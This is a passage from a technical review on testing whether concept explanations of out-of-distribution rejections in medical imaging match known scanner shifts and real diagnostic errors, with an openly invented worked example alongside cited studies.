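*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six devices. One device scanned every specimen at two magnifications, so magnification is the only intended difference between those two images. The study keeps all scans of a specimen in the same data split. Otherwise, a detector might classify a scan as in-distribution only because it was trained on another scan of the same specimen.

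Paired images of the same tissue are more useful when they are labelled. The test set in *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2024) has 5,245 patches showing dividing cells in dog tumours, from slides that went through six scanners. Researchers can use a set like this to check whether the task model finds a cell on one scanner but misses the same cell on another. The set would have been larger if some images had not been misaligned, which is a common problem with pairs.

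All of these sets use tissue slides. The same slide can be scanned on five machines, but nobody should be exposed to the radiation of five mammograms to test a detector. MRI uses no ionising radiation, so repeated scans are more acceptable, and OASIS-3 includes T1- and T2-weighted scans of the same people. OpenMIBOOD compares these scans as two groups and does not use the pairing.

For most X-ray and CT work, a change of scanner within a hospital is therefore the best available record of what changed, but its usefulness depends on which patients were scanned on which machine. Dombrowski and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients in American emergency departments sometimes get lower-quality or less advanced imaging for similar symptoms. Where that happens, the choice of scanner is also related to who the patient is. Comparing the ages, diagnoses and wards of each scanner's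 patients would reveal some of these differences, and randomly assigning patients to scanners would make it unnecessary to guess at the rest.

Matching samples across hospitals holds fewer things constant. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) matches samples of the same tissue class from different centres. In the Camelyon slides, one Dutch centre's tiles are markedly more purple than another's. Matching by class prevents a difference in the mix of tissue classes from being mistaken for a difference in colour. But the samples are not matched by patient, so two tumour samples could still differ in grade or treatment. Matching on those as well would help, as far as the records allow.

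Rescanning slides at another site can sometimes strengthen a weak record of what changed. Suppose a detector trained on one hospital's tissue slides rejects 5% of them and 40% of a second hospital's. The second hospital could send 200 of its slides to the first for rescanning. If the rejection rate for those slides falls from 40% to 12%, the scanner accounts for 28 of the 35 extra percentage points. The other 7 must come from something rescanning doesn't change, such as the stain, the tissue preparation or the patients. Sending slides in the opposite direction might give a different split, because a scanner can affect a dark stain more than a pale one.

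## Scoring agreement between explanation and known shift

When people know what changed at a held-out scanner, they can count how often that change appears in the explanations. If scanner B produces flatter images than scanner A, "contrast" should often come first among the reasons for rejecting B's images. A high count is easy to misread, because a method may list contrast for almost any image.

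No published study appears to have scored concept explanations of rejections in this way at held-out clinical sites. Chhetri and colleagues come closest with CAPS, but their unfamiliar images came from new classes, and their expert judged features without comparing them with a known shift. The numbers for scanners A and B below are therefore invented. The measured results come from related tests. In most of these tests, researchers plant a defect in a task model and check whether explanations of its answers reveal it.

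### The procedure

1. List the concepts that the method can name. For each held-out condition, write down which concept should come first, how many top places (*k*) count as a match, and which near-synonyms count.
2. Set the detector's threshold on images from scanner A, then run it on new images from both scanners. If it rejects B's images no more often than A's, there is no response to the scanner to explain.
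3. Produce an explanation for every rejected image and keep the whole ranking of concepts.
4. Calculate how often the expected concept ranks first, and how often it is in the top *k*, among the rejected images from B.
5. Calculate the same rates for the familiar images from A that the detector wrongly rejected, for a random ranking, and for a randomised detector.

Whether near-synonyms count as matches can change a study's result. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests a method for finding shortcuts, which are features, such as a photograph's background, that a classifier relies on because they happen to correlate with the label. Its pre-registered hypothesis was that the method would confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets, with a precision of at least 0.5. The results did not support this under a strict matching rule, but did under a lenient rule in one training run. Someone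 who waits until after seeing the results to decide whether "hazy" counts as "low contrast" could therefore reach either conclusion.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses a check like the one in step 2. The study plants a sound in the training recordings, but counts it as a learned shortcut only if the classifier does significantly better on test recordings that contain the sound. An explanation has to name the sound only when the classifier passes this check. Otherwise, a correct explanation of a classifier that ignores the sound would count as a failure.

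### Choosing the expected concept

The expected concept should come from measuring images from both scanners, preferably images not used in the test, without looking at the detector's explanations.

Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, offer a way to judge how much of a difference a few properties account for. They describe a shift as a map *T* that moves the original data onto the new data, and they restrict *T* to simple maps, such as ones that change only *k* properties. The map's score is

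PercentExplained = 1 − *W*(*T*(A), B) / *W*(A, B)

where *W* is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one set would have to move to match the other. Suppose B's images are 3 units lower in contrast and 1 unit lower in sharpness, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The total is 3² + 1² = 10. Lowering the contrast of A's images by 3 leaves a distance of 1, so contrast explains 90% of the shift and is the natural choice for the expected concept.

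The share of the shift that contrast explains depends on the units. If sharpness were measured in units one-third the size, its gap would also be 3, and contrast would explain only 9/18, or 50%. Kulinski and Inouye warn that scaling can mislead. Dividing each property by its standard deviation on A's images is a reasonable default.

For images, they trained a network to redraw tissue patches from each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals in the style of the others. The redrawn patches suggested that each hospital has its own typical staining, which fits the view in *WILDS*. But they noticed that this kind of network can miss large changes in content, such as the change from people in hats to bald people in celebrity photographs. It might therefore miss a difference in the tumours themselves. They leave validating the explanation to whoever is investigating the shift.

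In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of shift against known answers, using computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained a network to predict concepts such as shape, size and position, altered a set of pictures, and calculated a test statistic *t* for the change in each predicted concept. A concept's shift score is its *t* divided by the sum of all the *t*s. When they altered size, size ranked first, and when they moved the shapes, the two position concepts ranked highest. They also included unaltered pictures to check for false alarms.

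Because these scores always add up to 1, some concept ranks first even when hardly anything has changed. Statistics of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give the leading concept a score of 60%, and so do statistics of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. Wijaya and colleagues use *p*-values to decide whether a shift exists, and any ranking of concepts needs a similar check. Their network recognised shape and size with 100% accuracy, which no network that identifies concepts in clinical images is likely to match on a new scanner.

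### Why 60% can mean very little

Suppose a method ranks "contrast" first for 240 of the 400 rejected images from scanner B (60%) and for 25 of the 50 rejected images from scanner A (50%), which has not changed. If the list has 20 concepts, the 60% is far above the 5% expected from a random ranking, but only 10 percentage points above the method's rate on scanner A.

The method ranked contrast first for 60% of the rejected images from scanner B and 50% of those from A, a ratio of 1.2. If an image is drawn at random from equal numbers of rejected A and B images, it has a 50% chance of coming from B. Learning that the method ranked contrast first raises that chance to only 0.60/(0.60 + 0.50), or 55%. If the method had ranked contrast first for just 5 of A's 50 images and still for 60% of B's, the ratio would be 6, and the same explanation would raise the chance to 86%.

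Raw counts are misleading here because they rise with the number of rejections. Out of 1,000 images from each scanner, the explanation ranks contrast first for 25 from A and 240 from B, almost a tenfold rise. But the detector rejects eight times as many images from B, so a method that picked contrast for half of all rejections, whatever the image, would still go from 25 to 200.

A ratio near 1 does not prove the explanations wrong, because the 50 rejected images might be the lowest-contrast images that scanner A produced. Measuring their contrast would help to settle this. If it is about average for scanner A, low contrast is very unlikely to be why the detector rejected these images and accepted the other 950.

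The score also covers only rejected images, which can be an unrepresentative sample of the shift. In the ink tests by Anthony and colleagues, for example, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Red ink would therefore be overrepresented among the rejected photographs, and a method that named "ink" only when it was red could score well. Anthony and colleagues labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images by colour, so someone could calculate agreement separately for each colour.

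### Randomised detectors

A method can still get a high ratio by describing the image without using the detector, because scanner B's images are low in contrast.

One control is to pick 400 images from B at random and explain them as if the detector had rejected them. If contrast comes first for 58% of these, the 60% mostly reflects what images from scanner B look like and is almost no evidence about what the detector responds to.

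Some methods, such as the one in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors*, use the detector's scores to choose or rank their concepts. The control for these methods should replace the detector itself. A tester could score images along a random direction in the activations, set the threshold to reject 5% of A's images, and rerun the entire explanation method. Repeating this for 100 random directions gives a range of agreement rates to compare with the real detector's 60%. The range will probably lie above the 5% chance level, because some random directions also respond to contrast.

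Popular explanation methods have failed controls like this one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random values, one layer at a time from the top. Guided backpropagation and several related methods still produced much the same heatmaps, although the upper layers no longer contained anything the network had learned.

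Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at or near random values and trained the rest as usual. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model through its features, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common scores do not always separate SAEs trained on real networks from those trained on randomised ones. Both studies tested language models, but Wesp and colleagues' control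 with an untrained network gives some reason to expect the same in medical images. For a detector explained with SAE features, it would be worth also running the agreement test with a partly random SAE.

### What planted defects reveal

Researchers can test an explanation with more certainty by planting a defect than by changing the scanner, because they know what the model relies on. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. Most heatmaps did highlight the background.

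The same study gave images of clothing to two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits, and compared their heatmaps. The heatmaps often looked alike, with a structural similarity of 0.41 to 0.92 depending on the method (1 means identical), but for most methods the two networks' rankings of the pixels were nearly uncorrelated. A person looking at the digit network's heatmap could easily miss that the image was unlike anything the network had seen.

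Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) moved to clinical images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and planted a hospital's "MGH" tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of children before puberty. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the planted signal if, when they added the signal to clean images from other classes, the network predicted the signal's class more than 85% of the time. For normal networks, this rate had to be below 10%.

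This gave them a comparison like the one between scanners B and A. The table shows how similar simple gradient heatmaps are to a map that highlights only the tag.

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The similarity of 0.65 for hand X-rays is less encouraging when compared with the 0.56 beside it. For dogs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag slightly more when the network was not using it.

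Concept explanations did better, but only for visible signals that were on the list of concepts tested. Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on each concept vector. When the list included the tag or the stripes, TCAV's rankings showed which network relied on them, and it didn't falsely flag the normal network. It missed the blur even when blur was on the list. When the tag was not on the list, the rankings of the remaining concepts were statistically indistinguishable between the two networks.

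Their study of 200 users agreed with this. Only users who were warned about possible shortcuts and used TCAV reliably rejected the defective models. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts that nobody has named in advance.

TCAV's lack of false alarms may not carry over to other test images. *ICON decomposition* added a microscope-lens artefact to skin photographs and audited a classifier trained without it. As the artefact became more strongly linked to melanoma in the audit images, a linear probe gave it up to 12% of the total importance, although the correct share was zero. For a timestamp that no classifier had been trained on, the usual type of concept vector gave a share between 0.5% and 11%, depending on small changes in the audit images. ICON stayed below 1% in both tests because it accounts for all the concepts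 and the label together. The images used to test an explanation can therefore produce a false agreement. If low contrast and cancer are correlated in the images from B, the test should include a version in which they aren't.

An explanation is less likely to match a defect by chance when the defect is tested at several levels rather than one. In the ICON experiments, the artefact's share of the importance in the classifier's output rose from about 0% to 43% as the proportion of training melanomas with the artefact rose from 0% to 90%. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100% and correlates the strength of the concept explanations with the network's measured reliance on the shortcut. The nearest clinical equivalent is a condition with recorded levels, such as surgical smoke. Among rejected frames, "smoke" should be the top-ranked explanation more often in heavy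 smoke than in medium smoke, and seldom in clear frames.

### Conceptual counterfactuals

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran the planted test that most resembles the agreement procedure. Their method looks for the concepts that, if added to an image or removed from it, would correct the classifier's mistake. Let *b* be the image's activations and *cᵢ* the vector for concept *i*. The method finds the weights *wᵢ* that minimise

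−log *p*(correct class | *b* + Σ *wᵢcᵢ*) + α Σ|*wᵢ*| + β‖*w*‖

The first term rewards correcting the mistake, and the other two keep the changes few and small. Limits on each *wᵢ* prevent the method from adding a concept the image already has or removing one it lacks. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation. To explain a rejection, one could replace the first term with the detector's score.

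Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers, each with one planted link. In one, for example, every training picture of a dog also contained snow, so the classifier often failed on dogs without snow. They explained 50 mistakes for each classifier and counted how often the planted concept was among the top three of about 150. It was there 95% of the time on average, compared with 2% for random picks. They also explained the same images with a control classifier that had no planted link, for which the paper gives an average of 4%. (The 20 separate results average 6.7%.)

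The separate results are more informative than the averages:

| Planted link | Planted classifier | Control classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs with snow | 100% | 0% |
| Dogs with grass | 70% | 0% |
| Cats with cabinets | 100% | 18% |
| Dogs with horses | 100% | 50% |
| Birds with water | 96% | 66% |

The control rate was zero for 17 of the 20 links, which is strong evidence that the method usually responds to what the classifier has learned. Birds with water are an important exception, because an ordinary classifier also gets the "water" explanation two-thirds of the time. The 70% for dogs with grass is therefore far better evidence than the 96% for birds with water. A test on several scanners should report each scanner's control rate for the same reason.

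Abid and colleagues chose the top three partly because related concepts such as "muzzle" and "dog" sometimes took the first two places. This is sensible, but a tester who chooses *k* after seeing the rankings will tend to pick a value that inflates the score.

Abid and colleagues also came close to a test on a held-out clinical site. A classifier for pneumothorax (air around the lung), trained on frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, had an AUROC of 0.903 on images from there and 0.779 on images from Stanford, which include side views. They took 150 side views that the classifier got wrong, and "lateral view" was the strongest concept to remove in all 150.

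This experiment had no control. A classifier trained on both views would be a better control than frontal images. If "lateral view" still came first when that classifier got side views wrong, the explanation would reflect the type of image more than any gap in training. Frontal images would not make a good control because the limits on the weights stop the method from removing a side view that isn't there, so the rate would be close to zero by design. The method explained a classifier's mistakes, so the 150 out of 150 result doesn't show that it could explain a detector's rejections.

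### Shifts with no matching concept

Some held-out conditions match no concept on the list. Suppose scanner C has new software that leaves a faint grid on every image, and the list has no concept for a grid. Scanner C should stay in the test, with "none of these" as the expected answer, because dropping it would make the method look better than it is. The method needs a way to give that answer, for instance when no concept score is far from its usual range. Evaluators should report how often the method answers "none of these" for C, where that is right, and for B, where it is wrong.

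Abid and colleagues' method cannot report that the right concept is missing from its list. When they removed the planted concept, the method returned others. For dogs with beds, the top five included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard", which are useful hints. For dogs with snow, the top five were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and few people would guess snow from those.

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists an incomplete set of concepts as a separate way for concept models to fail, in which no final classifier built on those concepts can restore the original pattern of predictions. ICON measures something similar, the share of a layer's variation that none of the listed concepts explains. A large unexplained share would be a good reason to answer "none of these", although it can also arise when the network encodes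 a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot detect.

Another option is to test explanations with decoys. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) looks for the features behind a model's loss of performance on tabular data. ("Concept shift" there means a change in how features relate to labels, and is unrelated to named concepts.) It uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that resemble them statistically but carry no extra information about the outcome. A real feature counts only if it scores higher than its copy. Someone testing explanations could similarly add 20 meaningless directions to a list of 20 concepts. If these decoys came first for nearly half of C's rejected images, the real names would deserve no more trust than the decoys.

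### Patients and sites

The ratio of 1.2 is less certain than one might expect from 450 rejected images. If every image were independent, its 95% interval would be about 0.9 to 1.6, and the interval for the ratio of 6 would be about 2.6 to 14. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 rejected images from scanner A. Running the detector on 4,000 images from A would take little effort and produce about 200 wrong rejections, which would make the interval much narrower.

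But each woman has several mammograms, and these are not independent because their explanations will tend to agree. If the rejected images came in pairs from the same woman and both nearly always got the same explanation, the interval for 1.2 would widen to about 0.8 to 1.8.

Resampling by patient accounts for this without assuming how similar the images are. Each resample contains as many patients from each scanner as the original list, drawn at random from that list with repeats allowed. It includes every image from each patient drawn, even the accepted ones, because the number of rejections would also vary in a new sample. Each of 2,000 resamples gives new values for both rates and their ratio, and the interval is the middle 95% of the ratios.

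Resampling scanner B's patients shows how much the result might change with other women on the same machine, but not how well the explanations would do on scanner C, where sharpness may have changed instead. The sample size for that second question is the number of held-out sites, so scanner B counts as one however many patients it has.

Suppose a method passes at a site if the interval for its ratio lies wholly above 2. If test sites were drawn at random from all hospitals, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of hospitals where the method passes would be 5% after one pass at one site, 55% after five passes at five sites, and 74% after ten passes at ten sites. These figures are optimistic because test sites are never drawn at random.

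With several sites, the report should give each site's ratio separately, because a ratio pooled across all images would mostly reflect the largest hospital. A confidence interval for the average ratio should come from resampling sites, then patients within each site. With only two or three sites, that interval means little, so it is better to report only the separate ratios.

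## Whether the explanation points to real errors

The diagnosis on a rejected image may be right even when "low contrast" correctly describes how scanner B's images differ from scanner A's. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes images that resemble the training data from images on which the task model is correct. A model can generalise to an unfamiliar scanner, and can also fail on an image from the scanner that supplied its training data.

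Guérin and colleagues give an example using everyday photographs that they brightened. A network correctly classified 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of those brightened by a factor of 2, and 37.9% of those brightened by a factor of 4. Rejecting every photograph brightened by a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for each error caught.

The opposite mismatch appears in *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict cancer survival from CT scans. Changes in settings such as slice thickness and tube current generally made the predictions less accurate. Four common detectors had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.49 for the same changes, so they tended to score the altered scans as slightly more familiar than unaltered ones. The size of a shift also poorly predicts its harm. On eight non-clinical tasks in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026),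 standard tests detected a shift every time, but their results barely correlated (at most 0.19) with the drop in how often the model's prediction sets contained the right answer.

### Failure detection and the risk-coverage curve

Failure detection means ranking a task model's outputs by a score so that a system can withhold the wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) labels each image 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and judges the score by how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones. The paper criticises OOD detection research for aiming to catch failures but testing whether a score predicts an "outlier" label, which doesn't depend on the task model's answer.

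A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system rejects more images. *Coverage* is the share of images it keeps, and *risk* is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, a tester sorts the images from least to most suspicious, keeps only the first, then adds the others one at a time and recalculates the error rate at each step. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

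Suppose one of five images is misclassified. If the detector ranks that image as the most suspicious, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 20%, and the AURC is 4%. If it ranks that image as the least suspicious, the error rates are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, and the AURC is about 46%. A random order gives an AURC of 20% on average, the same as the overall error rate, so an AURC is hard to interpret without knowing that rate.

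The AURC also depends on the task model's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues consider this an advantage because some failure detectors require retraining the model, which can change its accuracy. One such method, ConfidNet, had looked better than a rival at separating right answers from wrong ones on two sets of everyday photographs, but the rival made the classifier more accurate and left fewer undetected errors overall.

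### Counting errors on scanners A and B

In the running example, people have now checked the classifier's answer on all 2,000 images.

| | Rejected images | Wrong | Accepted images | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 50 | 5 (10%) | 950 | 95 (10%) |
| Scanner B | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 108 (18%) |
| Both | 450 | 85 (18.9%) | 1,550 | 203 (13.1%) |

In the bottom row, rejected images are wrong 5.8 percentage points more often than accepted ones, but the mix of scanners could explain most of this gap. Scanner B produced 89% of the rejected images and 39% of the accepted ones, and the classifier does worse on B. This mix alone would produce a gap of 4.4 points, even if rejection had no connection with errors within either scanner.

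Rejected and accepted images have the same error rate within scanner A. Within scanner B, the error rate is 2 points higher for rejected images, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 7 points if the images are independent. The detector rejects 40% of B's images and catches 43% of the errors there, barely more than random rejection would. It also withholds 320 correct answers. On B's risk-coverage curve, the error rate falls only from 18.8% at full coverage to 18.0% at 60% coverage.

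A single summary for several sites should average the gaps *within* sites. The Mantel–Haenszel method does this, giving more weight to sites with many images in both groups. Here it gives 1.7 points, less than a third of the pooled gap. Pooling can also hide a detector's usefulness, for example when most of its rejections come from a site where the classifier makes few errors.

### Repeating the comparison for each concept

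An average over all the rejected images can conceal one concept that does accompany errors. Suppose the explanations for scanner B name three concepts:

| Concept ranked first | Rejected images | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 240 | 43 (18%) |
| Text label | 100 | 16 (16%) |
| Blur | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| *Accepted images from B* | 600 | 108 (18%) |

Diagnoses are wrong as often on images rejected for low contrast as on images the detector accepted, to the nearest percentage point. A radiologist would therefore be mistaken to read "low contrast" as a warning about the diagnosis, however well the explanation matches the change of scanner. The error rate on images rejected for blur appears to differ from the rate on accepted images. Its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 48%, or wider if several images come from the same woman.

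When 20 concepts are tested, one may well appear linked to errors by chance. Even if none were related to errors, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A tester should either choose the concept in advance or select it using data from half the patients and confirm the link in the rest.

This comparison covers only images that the detector rejected. To test whether low contrast goes with errors across all images, a tester can measure the contrast of all 1,000 images from scanner B, divide them into five bands by contrast, and compare the classifier's error rate in each. If the classifier is wrong about 19% of the time in every band, contrast does not predict its errors on that scanner, even if it affects which images the detector rejects.

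Missed cancers need to be counted separately because they barely affect the overall error rate. If 1% of the images show cancer, the 400 rejected images contain about four cancers, so almost all the errors are false alarms. The labelled sample therefore needs extra cancer cases from each scanner. Comparing images within breast density groups would also help, because density can affect both contrast and errors.

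Clinical studies of explained rejections rarely test whether the explanations point to real errors. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging models that explain their answers with stored examples, found only four core studies that explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. It recommends reporting risk-coverage curves under controlled changes of scanner, site and pathology, and checking that the explanations remain stable.

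### Earlier benchmarks based on errors

Researchers have measured failures much more often without explanations than with them. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without distribution shift and concluded that failure detection was far from solved.

Jaeger and colleagues then added shifts, including the held-out hospital in Camelyon17. One network misclassified about 6% of patches from the familiar hospitals. Ranking patches by maximum softmax probability gave an AURC of 1.0% at the familiar hospitals and 14.3% at the held-out hospital. A method that trains the classifier with an option to abstain had a better AURC at the familiar hospitals, 0.4%, but a worse one at the held-out hospital, 27.3%. Anyone choosing between the two methods by their AURC at the familiar hospitals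 would have picked the one that did worse at the held-out hospital.

They also tested the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer. At the held-out hospital its AURC was 9.5%, compared with 6.3% for maximum softmax probability. Across all their datasets, no method consistently beat softmax-based scores, although OOD detectors did best when the images came from entirely unrelated classes. (A practical warning from the same study is that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax values to exactly 1 and so loses their order. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit.)

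Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended this work to four biomedical tasks. These are the AURCs for maximum softmax probability, in percent:

| Task | Familiar images | New site or batch | New variants of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 15.3 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 32.4 | – |
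| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | – | 12.1 |

New clinical sites hardly affected the skin-lesion classifier, but new types of lesion made it close to useless. The new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, much like the malignant lesions in the training data. One OOD method was the best of those tested when Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York was the held-out site, but it did poorly when a Barcelona hospital was held out. Results from one held-out site may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same disease.

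Bungert and colleagues also plotted the classifier's activations to see where failures occurred. Some malignant lesions from Memorial Sloan Kettering were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and the classifier confidently called them benign. Their activations lay deep among those of benign lesions, so a detector based on distance would probably have accepted these images. Explanations of rejections cannot warn clinicians about errors on images that the detector accepts.

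### Expected performance drop

Segmentation needs a different measure because an outline can be partly right. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, proposed the expected performance drop, or EPD. They set the threshold to keep 95% of familiar scans, apply the detector to unfamiliar ones, and calculate

EPD = average of (*S*₀ − *S*) × *a*

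where *S*₀ is the task model's average score on familiar scans, *S* is its score on one unfamiliar scan, and *a* is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it rejects it. The usual score is Dice, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1. A detector can get a low EPD by rejecting scans on which the model fails, and loses nothing by accepting scans on which it works.

The study used two task models, one for lung nodules on CT and one for a benign tumour of the hearing nerve on MRI. The table shows results for a simple detector that compares histograms of image brightness.

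| Change | EPD with no rejection | AUROC of the detector | EPD with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, new scanner | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| CT, artificial stretching | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| MRI, new scanner | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| MRI, noise in the raw signal | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| MRI, motion | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The detector recognised the new MRI scanner perfectly, although the change cost the model only 0.03 in Dice. It was much worse at recognising the new CT scanner, where the model lost 0.32. An explanation that named the scanner would be true in both cases, but only the CT scans gave a clinician much reason to distrust the outline. (The scans for each new scanner came from another dataset, so patients and annotators may have differed as well.)

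EPD also counts every rejected image as zero loss, so even random rejection can lower it. In the running example, with accuracy in place of Dice, the classifier is right on 90% of A's images and 81.2% of B's, so the EPD on B is 0.088 with no rejection. The detector keeps 60% of B's images, and accuracy on those is 0.08 below accuracy on A, so the EPD falls to 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048. Rejecting 400 of B's images at random would lower it almost as far, to 0.053. Vasiliuk and colleagues require a detector to keep 95% of familiar scans, which prevents it from rejecting everything, but it could still reject every scan from a scanner the model handles well. Reports should therefore give the share of scans rejected and the EPD for random rejection at that share.

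The measure does allow a fair comparison between rejecting scans and improving the task model. After Vasiliuk and colleagues trained the CT model on artificially varied images, the model without a detector produced fewer false positives on unfamiliar scans than any combination of model and detector they tested.

### Detecting shifts or handling them

That result fits the broader objection from Li and colleagues, who think small adjustments cannot fix the usual detectors. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

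Even useful features may not help if the detector gives them too little weight. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated one unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, and a hospital cannot know in advance which directions it will need.

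*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) gives a clinical example in fetal ultrasound. For almost every method tested, a network trained to recognise the scanner detected strong changes in image quality better than networks trained on three other tasks. A hospital could use such a network as its detector, but because it would play no part in the diagnosis, it seems even less likely to show when the diagnosis is wrong.

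Li and colleagues also question the goal. For mild covariate shift, such as images from another hospital, they think most users would rather have a model that copes than one that flags the difference. The two aims can conflict. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers reduced its accuracy on shifted everyday photographs by more than 10%. (Not every poor detection result reflects a deep problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had placed a class from the training data among its unfamiliar images, and correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.)

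The best reply is that rejecting unfamiliar inputs guards against errors that no labelled set has measured. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) makes this safety argument, because models are known to fail when they extrapolate and those failures can harm patients. Labelled sets can easily miss rare problems. A problem that affects one image in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. Even if a classifier is right on all 30 pacemaker images in a test set, its true error rate on such images could still be nearly 10%.

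Aviation researchers treat detecting shift and detecting error as complementary goals. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recommend separate monitors for operating conditions the system wasn't designed for, for inputs unlike the training data, and for signs that the model is failing. They describe unfamiliar inputs as threats that may or may not lead to errors.

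This is a good reason to keep a detector, but it does not support the error claim in an explanation. If nobody has tested the classifier on images with pacemakers, the system should display that fact to the radiologist, but it has no basis for adding that the pacemaker makes the diagnosis unreliable. The reply is weaker still for scanner B, because a count of the errors found no more among low-contrast rejections than among accepted images.

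### Concepts trained to predict failure

Another approach is to train a detector on errors from the start and use concepts as its inputs. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, did this for cancer segmentation. For the task model, they adapted MedSAM, a vision transformer, to outline tumours without prompts. They counted an outline as a failure if its quality score, such as Dice, was at or below a chosen threshold.

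They trained a separate SAE with 1,536 features on each of six layers (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11). They then trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict failure from all 9,216 feature activations. The failure labels came from the segmentation model's own training and validation data, where the correct outlines were known.

The prostate model used PI-CAI, a collection of 1,500 MRI scans from three Dutch centres, with 1,200 scans for training, 60 for validation and 240 for testing. Failed cases had fewer active features than successful ones, and those features were weaker. The difference was at least 1.8 standard deviations. It was still about 1.2 standard deviations on Prostate158, a set of 158 scans that neither the model nor the failure detector had used.

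The detector also transferred to Prostate158 without any retraining:

| Failure score | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features with XGBoost | 0.736 | 64.4% |
| Entropy | 0.531 | 97.8% |
| Mean softmax probability | 0.526 | 100% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.500 | 100% |
| Energy | 0.480 | 100% |

The paper swaps the two rates when it describes the last measure, but the heading above uses the usual definition. These results are some of the most direct evidence that concept-like features can predict clinical errors on a dataset kept out of training. Their practical value is still modest, because catching nearly all the failures would mean flagging almost two-thirds of the good outlines. The 95% interval for the AUROC is also wide, roughly 0.66 to 0.81 if each scan counts once.

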